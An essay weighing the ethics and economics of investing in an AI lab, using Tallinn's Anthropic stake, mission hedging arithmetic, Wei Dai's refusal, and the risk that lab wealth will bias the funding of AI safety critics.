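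A leading AI lab can speed up the race or slow it down. thezvi writes that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its good practices, and doubts that this trade-off is worthwhile. Tallinn was more hopeful about the Mythos decision, telling Hsu that when one company holds back a model, it may relieve the pressure on the others. He has also written that a world in which he had refused to invest in Anthropic does not seem obviously better to him, though he accepts that the difference may not have shown yet.

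## Can profits from AI shares pay for making AI safe?

Even a shareholder whom a lab ignores can eventually sell the shares and give the money away. Tallinn said in 2025 that he invests in AI and spends the proceeds on safety because he gives more when he is richer, and because the world needs his donations more if AI progresses faster.

These reasons favour AI shares, which should be worth most when safety work is most urgent. If progress stalled, Tallinn would have less to give, but researchers would have more time. According to ERR's summary, Rauno Miljand, who helps run Metaplanet, told The Wall Street Journal that it would be good news if Anthropic's value fell to zero, because that would probably mean nobody had built superintelligence and humanity had gained some extra years.

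### Mission hedging

A foundation that objects to a company usually either sells its shares or ignores the objection and seeks the best return. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, the economist Roth Tran (2017) proposed a third option, which she called mission hedging. A foundation may do best by owning more of the company it opposes than an ordinary investor would.

The American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019) gives the example of a foundation that fights smoking and owns tobacco shares. If the tobacco company weakens a law against advertising, its shares rise and the foundation has more money to fight back. If the company goes bankrupt, the foundation loses its investment but no longer needs the money.

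In Roth Tran's model, a foundation divides its endowment among several assets. Some event then changes the value of those assets and the amount of harm in the world. The foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm and judges its success by how much harm remains.

The hedge works if an extra dollar does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran describes two ways this can happen. The damage may accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or the remedy may work in proportion to the problem. For example, a campaign that persuades one smoker in a hundred to quit helps twice as many people if twice as many smoke. If a dollar does the same good however bad the problem is, the foundation gains nothing from having more money in the bad case.

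For a small shift of money from asset *k* to asset *j*, the expected gain per dollar is

E[*U*] × E[*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ] + Cov(*U*, *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ),

where *U* is the good that an extra dollar would do, *r* is an asset's return, E is an average over possible outcomes, and Cov is the covariance. The first term counts any difference in average returns. The covariance is positive if asset *j* tends to do better than asset *k* when money is most useful. An ordinary investor cares about returns and risk, but has no reason to care whether a gain arrives when smoking is rising.

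### An example with AI shares

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. An investor can buy AI shares, which do well only if progress is fast, or a neutral asset that gains 50% either way. A dollar spent on safety does 4 units of good if progress is fast and 1 unit if it is slow.

| Per dollar invested | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares become | $2.50 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
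| The neutral asset becomes | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Good done with AI shares | 10 | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| Good done with the neutral asset | 6 | 1.5 | 3.75 |

Both investments make the same average profit, but the AI shares do 40% more good. The whole 1.5-unit difference comes from the covariance term in Roth Tran's formula.

AI shares could be worth buying even if they were a poor investment by ordinary standards. If their returns in both cases were about 29% lower, a dollar invested in them would become only $1.07 on average, but it would still do as much good as a dollar in the neutral asset. So Tallinn could have been mission hedging even though he reportedly doubted that Anthropic would be profitable, as long as he thought the shares would pay well if AI advanced quickly. If he expected no profit even then, he must have invested for other reasons.

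The result depends heavily on the assumption that money is more useful when progress is fast. If a dollar spent on safety did 1 unit of good in both cases, the two investments would be equally good. If it did less good in the fast case, perhaps because researchers had no time to use it, the neutral asset would be better.

Miljand also doesn't mention that the hedge can fail if another lab beats Anthropic to superintelligence. Anthropic's shares could collapse as a result, leaving Tallinn with less money and the world in at least as much danger. If this happened in half of the fast cases, and the shares then fell to 50 cents on the dollar, they would do 3.25 units of good on average, which is less than the neutral asset does.

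An investor can reduce this problem by buying shares in several companies that would profit from fast progress. Roth Tran similarly suggests that foundations that do not want to own an objectionable company directly could buy a group of shares whose prices move with it. Tallinn has spread his money to some extent. According to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, he put $20 million into Situational Awareness, an investment fund started by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. His indirect stake in SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth $250 million at the end of 2025 and possibly more than $400 million after SpaceX went public. Both investments are small compared with his Anthropic shares.

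### When buying the shares makes the problem worse

Roth Tran's basic model assumes that the foundation's purchase does not increase the harm it wants to prevent. Her fuller version drops this assumption and adds two other possible drawbacks, lost donations and the discomfort of owning the shares. She thinks the purchase adds little to the harm in most cases, because foundations usually buy shares from other investors. One study she cites estimated that environmentally minded investors would need to supply at least 20% of the money invested in polluting companies before their refusal to invest led those companies to clean up.

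Tallinn bought new shares, so Anthropic received his money. His investment fits Roth Tran's assumption only to the extent that he took another investor's place. He seems to have tried to make sure that he did, since Ámbito reports that before the Series A he asked Amodei to look for rival offers from venture capital funds.

In the example, the hedge's advantage disappears if enlarging the lab does 1.5 units of harm per dollar invested. If 90% of the investment displaces other money, only 10 cents of each dollar enlarges the lab, so each extra dollar the lab receives would have to do 15 units of harm. That is almost four times the good a safety dollar does when progress is fast. If only half the investment displaces other money, 3 units of harm per extra dollar are enough. Mission hedging is therefore a reasonable defence of buying into a funding round that was easy to fill, but a much weaker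 defence of rescuing a lab that nobody else would fund.

Now that Anthropic is on the stock exchange, anyone can hedge without giving the company money. But new buyers cannot expect profits like Tallinn's. Another 260-fold rise from the listing price would value Anthropic at about $390 trillion, roughly three times the world's yearly economic output. The current price already reflects the rapid progress that investors expect, so new buyers will profit most if AI advances even faster.

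### What the shares are worth

Forbes' estimates imply that Tallinn's investment of about $60 million had nearly tripled in value every year and was worth $15.6 billion at the listing price. The table shows his estimated stake through 2026, assuming he has sold nothing.

| Date | Share price or company valuation | Value of Tallinn's stake | Multiple of $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, last private round | $965 billion valuation | $11.1 billion | 185 |
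| November, listing price | $83 | $15.6 billion | 260 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $21 billion | 350 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $18.3 billion | 304 |
| 24 November, low point | under $83 | under $15.6 billion | under 260 |

Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) notes that estimates of Jaan Tallinn's stake in Anthropic differ by billions of euros. The share price is also unstable. Between the first trade and 24 November, the stake lost more than $5 billion on paper, about thirty times the total he is known to have given to AI safety.

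The shares Moskovitz gave to a nonprofit have also risen to several times their value when he gave them. If he transferred the $500 million worth at the March 2025 price, they would have been worth about $7.4 billion at the listing, or about $2.9 billion if he transferred them at the September 2025 price.

Tallinn's early investment in Anthropic was, on paper, a very successful way to make money for safety. If 90% of his money displaced other investors' money, he added about $6 million to Anthropic's funds and received shares worth $2,600 for each dollar he added. These sums are not directly comparable, because a dollar may do far more at a lab's founding than it does now. Still, the ratio is so large that the hedge looks good under a wide range of guesses about displacement, if Tallinn can sell the shares in time and spend the money well.

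### What Tallinn has given so far

Tallinn was a large donor before Anthropic's shares were worth much. In 2020, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* committed him to a minimum amount of giving each year through 2024. The minimum for 2024 was 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency Ether, which was $2,100, so he owed $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports that he funded $51 million in grants, plus $2 million in administration and software.

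This formula made his giving grow with his wealth, as his policy requires, but it tied the amount to the wrong asset for a hedge. There is no strong reason to expect ether to rise when AI progresses quickly, so it is closer to the neutral asset in the example. A similar promise based on Anthropic shares would be much larger. Giving away 5% of Tallinn's estimated stake each year at the listing price would amount to about $780 million, fifteen times his grants in 2024.

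Tallinn has made no such promise in public, and CzechCrunch reported after the listing that he had not announced what he would do with the money, though Miljand has said he is working out how to use it for humanity's benefit. Given his record, much of it will probably go to safety. Estimates of his past giving range from more than $140 million to about $170 million, two to three times what he invested in Anthropic. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic profits have paid for any of that giving, and the pledge that bound him ended in 2024.

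Tallinn distributes much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds. In 2025, twelve evaluators estimated how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant. A group might badly need its first $100,000, for example, but have little use for its fifth. Tallinn stated how far he wanted to defer to each evaluator, a computer program combined these judgements, and he could make final adjustments.

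The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in grants in 2025, but it recommended $34.33 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The largest grant, just over $2 million, was for the AI Futures Project. The AI Policy Institute and Yudkowsky's institute were each due about $1.6 million, and SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, $1.5 million. About $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipients also raise money from others.

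Although these sums are large for small nonprofits, they are a tiny fraction of his fortune. The whole 2025 round came to 0.2% of the value of his Anthropic stake at the listing price. His giving has followed the money he can spend, and he can't yet spend most of his wealth.

### Will the money arrive in time?

Tallinn could not sell his Anthropic shares in the first weeks after the listing. Ámbito reports that the lock-up lasts up to a year for some shareholders who own more than 0.5% of the company. Tallinn owns an estimated 1.15%, so he may have to wait until November 2027 to sell some of his shares. If his estimate of how soon AI could cause human extinction is right, the delay could use up a large part of the time left.

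He conceded in 2025 that his policy does not work very well if AI becomes dangerous very soon, because his shares are hard to sell. The example can show how serious this is. Suppose he can sell only a fraction *f* of the AI shares in time if progress is fast, and the rest do no good. The neutral asset is easy to sell. The AI shares then do

½ × 2.5*f* × 4 + ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 5*f* + 0.25

units of good on average. This equals the neutral asset's 3.75 when *f* is 0.7. If he can sell less than 70% of the shares in time, he would have done better with the neutral asset.

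Anthropic shares rose so much more than the shares in the example that Tallinn could sell a much smaller fraction and still do well. Even 1% of his stake was worth $156 million at the listing price, more than double his original investment and about three times his grants in 2024. But if the crisis came before the lock-up ended, he could not sell any shares, however much they had gained. Mission hedging with these shares works best if AI progresses fast enough to make Anthropic extremely valuable, but the crisis comes a few years after the listing.

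Giving the money away also takes time. A grant round generally takes six to eight months from launch to the announcement of recommendations, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026). If Tallinn sold shares in November 2027 and only then started a round, applicants would hear the result between May and July 2028, and would still have to hire people and do the work. He can shorten the delay by starting the round before he sells. The fund also makes faster "speculation grants", and had given out more than $6 million this way by the time it announced its 2025 recommendations.

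Delay harms some kinds of work more than others. A political or advertising campaign can use a large donation within weeks, but training new researchers takes years, and later profits from AI shares cannot make up for a late start. A donor who expects rapid AI progress therefore has a reason to fund training early, with whatever money is available, and to save the profits from AI shares for work that can start quickly.

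Tallinn could have donated the $60 million in 2021 and 2022 instead of investing it. To match the good his stake could do now, each dollar donated then would have had to do as much good as about 260 dollars today. That seems unlikely, even though the field was much smaller then. But in 2021 nobody knew that the shares would rise 260-fold. With an expected return of two or three times the investment, the argument for donating early would have been much stronger.

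### Can the field use that much money?

At the current scale, money seems scarcer than good applicants. The 2025 round far exceeded its planned budget, and Tallinn has described competition for the fund's money as ridiculous. The excess was uneven, though. Evaluators who focused on freedom recommended about $14 million against a planned $2 million to $4 million, while those who focused on fairness recommended $1.8 million, slightly less than planned.

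How the field handles a few tens of millions of dollars is a poor guide to how it would handle billions. Tallinn has estimated that the world spends under $1 billion a year on AI safety, so his stake alone could cover more than fifteen years of spending at that rate. Many organisations could not double their staff quickly without hiring weaker people, and the supply of experienced researchers is limited. If donors compete for these researchers, much of the extra money will go into higher salaries.

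Another problem is that other donors own the same shares. Anthropic's seven founders promised in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*. Each has roughly 240 million shares, so at the listing price they have promised about $110 billion, seven times the value of Tallinn's stake. Not all of it will go to AI safety. But if AI progresses quickly, all these donors will become rich at the same time, and each donor's dollar will add less because the others will already be funding the same work.

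Delo reports that the coming wave of donations could raise the cost of saving one more child from disease or hunger from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more, once donors have paid for the cheapest measures. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) considers this good news, because it would mean that donors had already saved the children they could help most cheaply.

It is less good news for someone who bought AI shares as a hedge. Suppose the same threefold increase reduced the good done by a dollar of safety work when progress was fast from 4 units to 1.33. In the example, the AI shares would then do 1.92 units of good on average, and the neutral asset 1.75. The advantage of the AI shares would shrink from 1.5 units to less than 0.2, and the investor would have to sell 90% of them in time, rather than 70%, to keep any of that advantage.

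This objection is stronger against someone buying AI shares now than against Tallinn in 2021, because he could not have known that the founders would become so rich or promise so much. Donors also differ in what they want to fund. The founders may hesitate to pay for campaigns against their own company, whereas Tallinn has funded groups that want to halt the development of more powerful AI. Money for that kind of work may stay scarce even when money for technical research is plentiful.

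### Could the donations do harm?

Wei Dai doubts that more money would help even if it arrived in time. Someone asked him whether he regretted turning down the chance to invest in Anthropic, since he could have done a lot of good with 350 times the money. He said no. He finds it hard to identify people or projects he can confidently expect to do more good than harm, and he counts Anthropic among the many cases of well-meaning people making things worse.

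Part of Dai's difficulty is that he rarely finds people who share enough of his views for him to trust their strategy. When Yudkowsky's institute was trying to design a safe superintelligence, Dai thought it should campaign for a halt to AI development instead. It now does, but Dai worries that it is too confident that AI will have dangerous aims and pays too little attention to other risks. He thinks that if controlling AI turned out to be fairly easy, which he considers unlikely, the institute's confidence could cause a backlash and leave those other risks unaddressed. He has often regretted directing money to other people's projects and thinks the overall effect may have been harmful.

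Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and the safety research that went into ChatGPT somewhat support his doubt, because the donors and researchers had thought carefully about the risks.

Such doubts can greatly weaken the case for mission hedging. Suppose a safety donation has a 60% chance of doing the intended good and a 40% chance of doing an equal amount of harm. On average, each dollar then does only a fifth as much good, and the advantage of AI shares in the example falls from 1.5 units to 0.3. At even odds, the advantage disappears. If donations did more harm than good on average, the hedge would make things worse, because it would supply the most money when mistakes were most harmful.

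Dai concludes that giving would have to be clearly beneficial to justify investing in Anthropic for the profits. That standard is reasonable for someone who also believes that the investment itself does harm, but it is too strict for someone who thinks the money almost entirely displaces other investors' money, because even a modest average benefit would then be enough. Dai also treats safety donations as more alike than they are. For example, paying METR to test new models seems much less likely to backfire than paying for a new lab.

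Tallinn has also said that uncertainty about whether a grant would help or harm comes up repeatedly in the fund's debates over grants. Consulting twelve evaluators reduces the risk that one person's mistake will determine where the money goes. But they can still make the same mistake, and Tallinn decides how much weight each of them gets.

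## Does owning shares signal approval or bias the owner's judgement?

When Wei Dai turned down Anthropic shares in 2021, he was thinking less about his money than about what other people would infer from the investment and how owning the shares would affect his own opinions. Both concerns apply even if a popular lab would have raised the same money from someone else, which is the usual defence of investing in one.

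### Why Dai refused

Dai said in 2025 that he had declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round, which he remembers as valuing the company at $1 billion (Forge's estimate is $623 million). He did not want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that he expected Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. He also did not want to take part in work that he thought increased existential risk, or to bias his thinking and statements in Anthropic's favour.

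Anthropic had invited several people from the effective altruism movement and the community around Yudkowsky's essays to invest. Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement. He also considered a kinder explanation, that the founders wanted people worried about AI to hold them to account. But as he remembers the offer, people like him would have invested through a special purpose vehicle, a company that holds one investment on behalf of many people. Its manager, who was not known for worrying about AI, would have cast all the votes. Anthropic told him that this was common among startups. Dai accepts that, but notes that a manager can also let each investor direct their share of the votes.

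Startups use such vehicles partly to keep their list of shareholders short, so the arrangement is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. But it would have given Dai no vote, and Anthropic would have gained little from him except some money and his apparent approval.

Dai's reasons are hard to check. When a reader asked for proof that he had refused because of the risk, and not because he expected a poor return, the earliest evidence he could offer was a comment he wrote in 2023. He had kept quiet until then because his opinion of Amodei's views on safety came from a private document Amodei had written, and he thought it bad manners to discuss it in public. His silence limited what the refusal could achieve, since an engineer deciding whether to join Anthropic in 2021 could not have known that Dai had considered the company and declined to invest.

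Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was much more visible. His announcement had more than 100 million views, according to Infobae's *Un inversor de Anthropic advirtió que la IA puede llevar a la* (2026). Coxon said he left rather than try to change the company from inside because staying keeps the race going, which is similar to Dai's reason for not taking part.

### Can an investor disown the signal?

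Remmelt Ellen told Tallinn that people could reasonably take an investment in an AI company as an endorsement of its existence. Tallinn agreed and said the signal had given him pause too, but he still does not think the world would obviously be better without his investment. He was judging the investment's overall effect, so he could be right even if the signal did harm.

One reader told Dai that he could have bought the shares and said publicly that they were not an endorsement. Another replied that this rarely works, because a company may keep critics out of later rounds and let its investors know that it expects them not to complain. Tallinn called Anthropic's work dangerous in 2023 and, according to the Forbes estimate, invested only before then. He may have been kept out for his criticism, or he may not have wanted to join the later rounds. He wanted to stay a small investor, and those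 rounds ran to billions of dollars.

The same critic claimed that most of Anthropic's early talent joined because people in AI safety seemed to endorse it, and that this endorsement accounts for a very large part of the company's value. This probably overstates the investors' influence, since the founders' break with OpenAI was itself a signal to recruits. The argument is stronger when applied to the whole community, including the researchers and careers advisers who recommended Anthropic, than to the few people who bought shares.

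### One investor's act or everyone's policy

Tallinn concedes more to his critics when they ask what would happen if everyone in his position acted as he did, which he calls the view of functional decision theory (FDT). FDT treats a decision as the output of a way of reasoning that several people may share, and recommends the output that would have the best results if all of them produced it.

Suppose six worried investors each offer $20 million in a $120 million round, and venture firms would replace up to $80 million of it. The venture firms would fill the gap if one investor refused, but the company would be $40 million short if all six did. Now suppose that when one investor refuses, each of the other five independently refuses with some probability.

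| Chance that each of the others decides the same way | Average shortfall when one investor refuses |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0 |
| 10% | $9,400 |
| 50% | $4.4 million |
| 90% | $30.2 million |
| 100% | $40 million |

Tallinn thinks he and Dai plausibly belong to the same group of reasoners, which would put them somewhere in the lower rows. Dai suspects the right group for a typical human decision is tiny, perhaps only copies of oneself in other possible universes. People differ in their risk tolerance, ethics, attitudes to giving money away and trust in other people's intentions, all of which affect a decision to invest. Dai adds that nobody has worked out the mathematics of FDT well enough to apply it to humans with confidence.

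Tallinn observed that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have followed policies similar to his own. But the table assumes that if one of them had decided differently, the others would have too. Similar policies aren't enough to show this, since people can act alike because they know each other and read the same arguments.

Another participant in the exchange objected that if an investor refuses to buy shares only because he accepts functional decision theory (FDT), his refusal is correlated only with the refusals of the few other people who accept it. People who have the same worries but have never heard of FDT will invest, as he would have done without the theory.

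Dai relies instead on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. Under ordinary game theory, an investor should count what their own choice causes, including its effects on people who hear about it. Privately refusing to join a popular funding round therefore achieves almost nothing, but refusing publicly may persuade others. Common-sense ethics can forbid taking part even when refusing changes nothing. For example, a chemist who declines to work on nerve gas does not have to show that nobody else would take the job.

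Tallinn may have conceded too much. Even if all six investors in the example reason alike, they still have to compare everyone investing with everyone refusing. If they all refuse, the lab is $40 million short, but they also give up the profits they would have spent on safety. At the 260-fold gain that Forbes' figures imply for Tallinn by the time of the listing, their $120 million would have become about $31 billion. Nobody could have counted on that in 2021, and investing is still the worse policy if a small delay is worth more than the donations. But FDT only makes the investors responsible for the whole group's effect, good and bad, which doesn't by itself imply that they should refuse.

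### What ownership does to an owner's opinions

People who own part of a lab stand to lose money if they criticise it or campaign for laws that would lower its value. Ownership also puts them among people who want the lab to succeed. One of Dai's readers called this a huge moral hazard and expected people on Anthropic's side to put pressure on its investors. The reader thought that perhaps one investor in Anthropic had made the right choice, but that most had done nothing to counteract the problem.

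Personal ties can have a similar effect before anyone buys a share. According to Ellen, Holden Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest in Anthropic's first round. Karnofsky, whose wife co-founded the company, knew the team unusually well, so his advice may well have been sound, but Moskovitz could not have treated it as independent.

Tallinn sees a bias of this kind in other investors. He thinks venture capitalists tend to dismiss existential risk from AI because they start with a very strong belief that startups do good, and because doubting it would make it harder to raise money. He recalled an event in San Francisco where leading technology executives spoke of creating lots of externalities (effects on outsiders) as if these could only be good. Optimists may also be more likely to become venture capitalists, so venture capitalists' opinions do not prove that owning shares changed anyone's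 mind.

Employees who study safety while holding shares have a more direct conflict of interest. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a new Anthropic employee promised to live in a way that would make it easy to leave the company or to see the shares lose value, but admitted that the shares might still distort incentives. A commenter asked why someone whose job was to evaluate Claude's character would take shares at all. If the evaluation suggested that further training was unsafe, the evaluator could lose a great deal of money by reporting it.

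Mission hedging makes bias harder to avoid, because an owner who profits when AI advances quickly has an incentive to welcome fast progress and play down its dangers. Some donors have proposed moving money from Anthropic into other AI companies to spread their risk, but they would still have the same incentive. Selling the shares and buying something unrelated to AI would remove both the incentive and the hedge.

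Giving the profits away weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because a donor who plans to keep nothing still has more to give to favourite causes when the share price is high.

### A shareholder who wants training to stop

Tallinn's conduct is the best evidence against the worry that owning shares signals approval or biases the owner's judgement. In a BBC interview in December 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic's listing, he objected to AI systems helping to build more capable ones and said "that process needs to stop" (Dina 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He also told the BBC that governments were more aware of the danger than before but "still nowhere" (quoted in Hindustan Times).

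Tallinn also praised a government intervention as a step in the right direction, although it had stopped Anthropic, which he partly owned, from selling its best products. Infobae links his remark to June, when Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a US government order that barred foreigners from using them. The government acted after another company said it had broken through the protections on Mythos, and it lifted the restrictions on 1 July.

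If a global moratorium cut Anthropic's shares to half their listing price, Tallinn's estimated stake would lose about $7.8 billion in value, more than 45 times everything he is known to have given to AI safety.

Critics suspect commercial motives. HotNews' *Avertisment al unuia dintre principalii investitori ai companiei Anthropic* notes that some people in Silicon Valley see AI leaders' alarming predictions as a way to create excitement about their own products. ERR reports the suspicion that large developers want limits to protect their lead over competitors. Tallinn's proposal would indeed let Anthropic keep selling its existing models, save it the cost of training new ones and stop its rivals from catching up.

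But a moratorium would probably still cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot. At its listing, the company was valued at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That price makes sense only if buyers expect much more growth, and much of the company's growth so far has come from better models. Tallinn also wants to stop the training of new models altogether, which is a much broader demand than a ban on the largest training runs. Dina reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, so a ban only on runs above that size would have allowed most of them.

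The timing of Tallinn's opinions also counts in his favour. He was worried about AI by 2009, before he owned any part of a lab. He led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In 2023, in *I invest in AI. It's the biggest risk to humanity*, he compared the way labs train AI to gain-of-function experiments, in which biologists give an organism new abilities. He said developers hope for useful abilities but do not know in advance which abilities the system will gain. So neither his first investment in Anthropic nor the company's later success has made him noticeably calmer about the technology.

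His other opinions could still be biased. He considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab in 2023, and he believes that his money hardly sped it up. Both beliefs are convenient for an early shareholder, and outsiders cannot yet check either one well. The moratorium he wants would also treat all labs alike, whereas the MisAnthropic Statement singles out Anthropic. He did not sign the statement, but that may be only because nobody asked him or because he disagreed with it. Dai has the opposite interest, since someone who has turned down a fortune would like to believe that accepting it would have been wrong.

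Tallinn is also an unusual case. He had campaigned about AI for more than a decade before he led Anthropic's first funding round, and journalists seek him out because it is odd for a shareholder to ask for a halt. Investors who changed their minds quietly, or decided to say nothing, would not appear in the news.

### Who will pay Anthropic's critics?

In 2026 the debate moved from what owners say to which groups they fund. Anthropic's founders have promised most of their wealth to charity, and many employees have pledged shares. Before the listing, one critic within effective altruism warned that the people who built the company would soon be the main funders of the organisations that are supposed to oversee it. The critic compared this to a drug company paying for the institute that tests its medicines. Even if the researchers are honest and the medicines work, the institute has a problem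 because it depends on the company's money and can no longer risk finding that the medicines don't work.

Donations from Anthropic's employees could favour some groups over others without any donor demanding anything. Employees would be drawn to groups whose tests feed into Anthropic's safety policy or whose research improves its models, and few would be drawn to groups that want Anthropic to stop. A commenter added that the bias begins with hiring, since most people who join Anthropic already agree with its approach. If so, they would fund much the same groups even if their shares had no influence on their thinking, and rules against conflicts of interest would not fix the imbalance.

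The critic predicted that over the following five years, money from Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding. The critic also predicted that groups recommending binding limits on AI would grow more slowly than other safety groups, and that METR's budget would grow more slowly than the budgets of evaluators closer to Anthropic. The critic would admit being wrong if sources outside the industry supplied more than half of the nonprofits' funding and safety groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

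The first prediction could easily come true. If other donors gave $1 billion a year, more than Tallinn's estimate of all current spending on AI safety, Anthropic's founders would pass 40% by giving about $670 million a year, or 0.6% of what they have promised. The predictions about who grows more slowly are better tests because they concern how the money affects criticism.

Another critic feared that nearly all of the money would pay for technical research and almost none for activism, treaties or raising awareness of the risks in China. The critic expected researchers who depend on the money to reassure the public while the companies raced ahead. That would be a serious loss if technical research cannot solve the problem in time, but the objection depends on the research being mostly useless or worse. A participant shared the worry about the imbalance but still thought the research was worth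 doing.

Tallinn's grants to Yudkowsky's institute show that an owner of AI shares can fund calls to stop AI development. But Dan Hendrycks has claimed that some safety groups kept quiet about Anthropic partly for fear of losing funding. The critics predict this kind of silence, though his claim is unverified. Groups that depend on one donor who favours a halt are not independent either, even though the donor agrees with them.

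### Possible remedies

Ellen suggested that Tallinn publish a list of his concerns about an AI company before investing in it. Engineers considering a job there could read the list, and outsiders could use it to hold the managers to account. It would also record what he thought before owning any shares, making later changes of mind easier to notice. Tallinn did not say whether he would publish such a list. The suggestion is good and would take little effort to follow. Its main drawback is that some founders would refuse the money, though a safety-motivated investor would learn something useful about those founders from the refusal.

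The Anthropic employee who defended the company against Ellen's essay used a private version of this idea. He wrote a list of reasons he would quit, including if the company severely violated its scaling policy or abolished its trust without a good replacement. He also resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as reasons to stay or keep quiet. Such rules help an honest person resist gradual pressure. But he has not published the full list, and he decides for himself whether anything on it has happened.

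Disclosure is simpler, but investors disclose little. The sizes of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's stakes are known only from estimates. If investors published their holdings and their plans for the proceeds, readers could judge how much each stands to lose from a given policy. Safety groups could also publish what share of their income comes from people who own AI shares. Readers would then know where to be suspicious, but groups that depend on this money would be no freer to speak.

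An owner could make grant-making more independent by giving shares to a foundation that sells them as soon as it can, holds no AI investments and chooses grants without consulting the donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is only partly independent because Tallinn keeps the final say, and the nonprofit that received Moskovitz's shares still has a financial interest in Anthropic's share price. Paying several years of a grant in advance would also help, because a group that already has the money can criticise its donor without putting upcoming salaries at risk.

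Governments and older foundations with no special stake in Anthropic have also started to fund AI safety. Small donors can help by funding work that AI wealth doesn't pay for. One participant in the 2026 debate urged them to stop giving to research charities, which had plenty of money, and instead support groups that can lobby without the limits American tax law places on charities.

Refusing to invest is the only remedy that prevents the conflict, but Dai himself noticed that people who refuse on ethical grounds end up with less money than people who don't, and so with less power over what happens next. If everyone who worried about AI had refused, the founders and ordinary investors would have owned all of Anthropic, and the groups that want to restrain it would probably have had smaller budgets.

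A conditional agreement would avoid part of this problem. In the discussion of Dai's account of his refusal, someone proposed that the largest owners of AI companies sign contracts to give up some of their power, which would take effect only if the others signed too. Worried investors could make a similar agreement before a funding round, each promising to stay out if enough of the others did. Nobody would sacrifice anything for a boycott too small to matter. One investor's promise could also affect what the others do even if they didn't reason the same way or believe in FDT.
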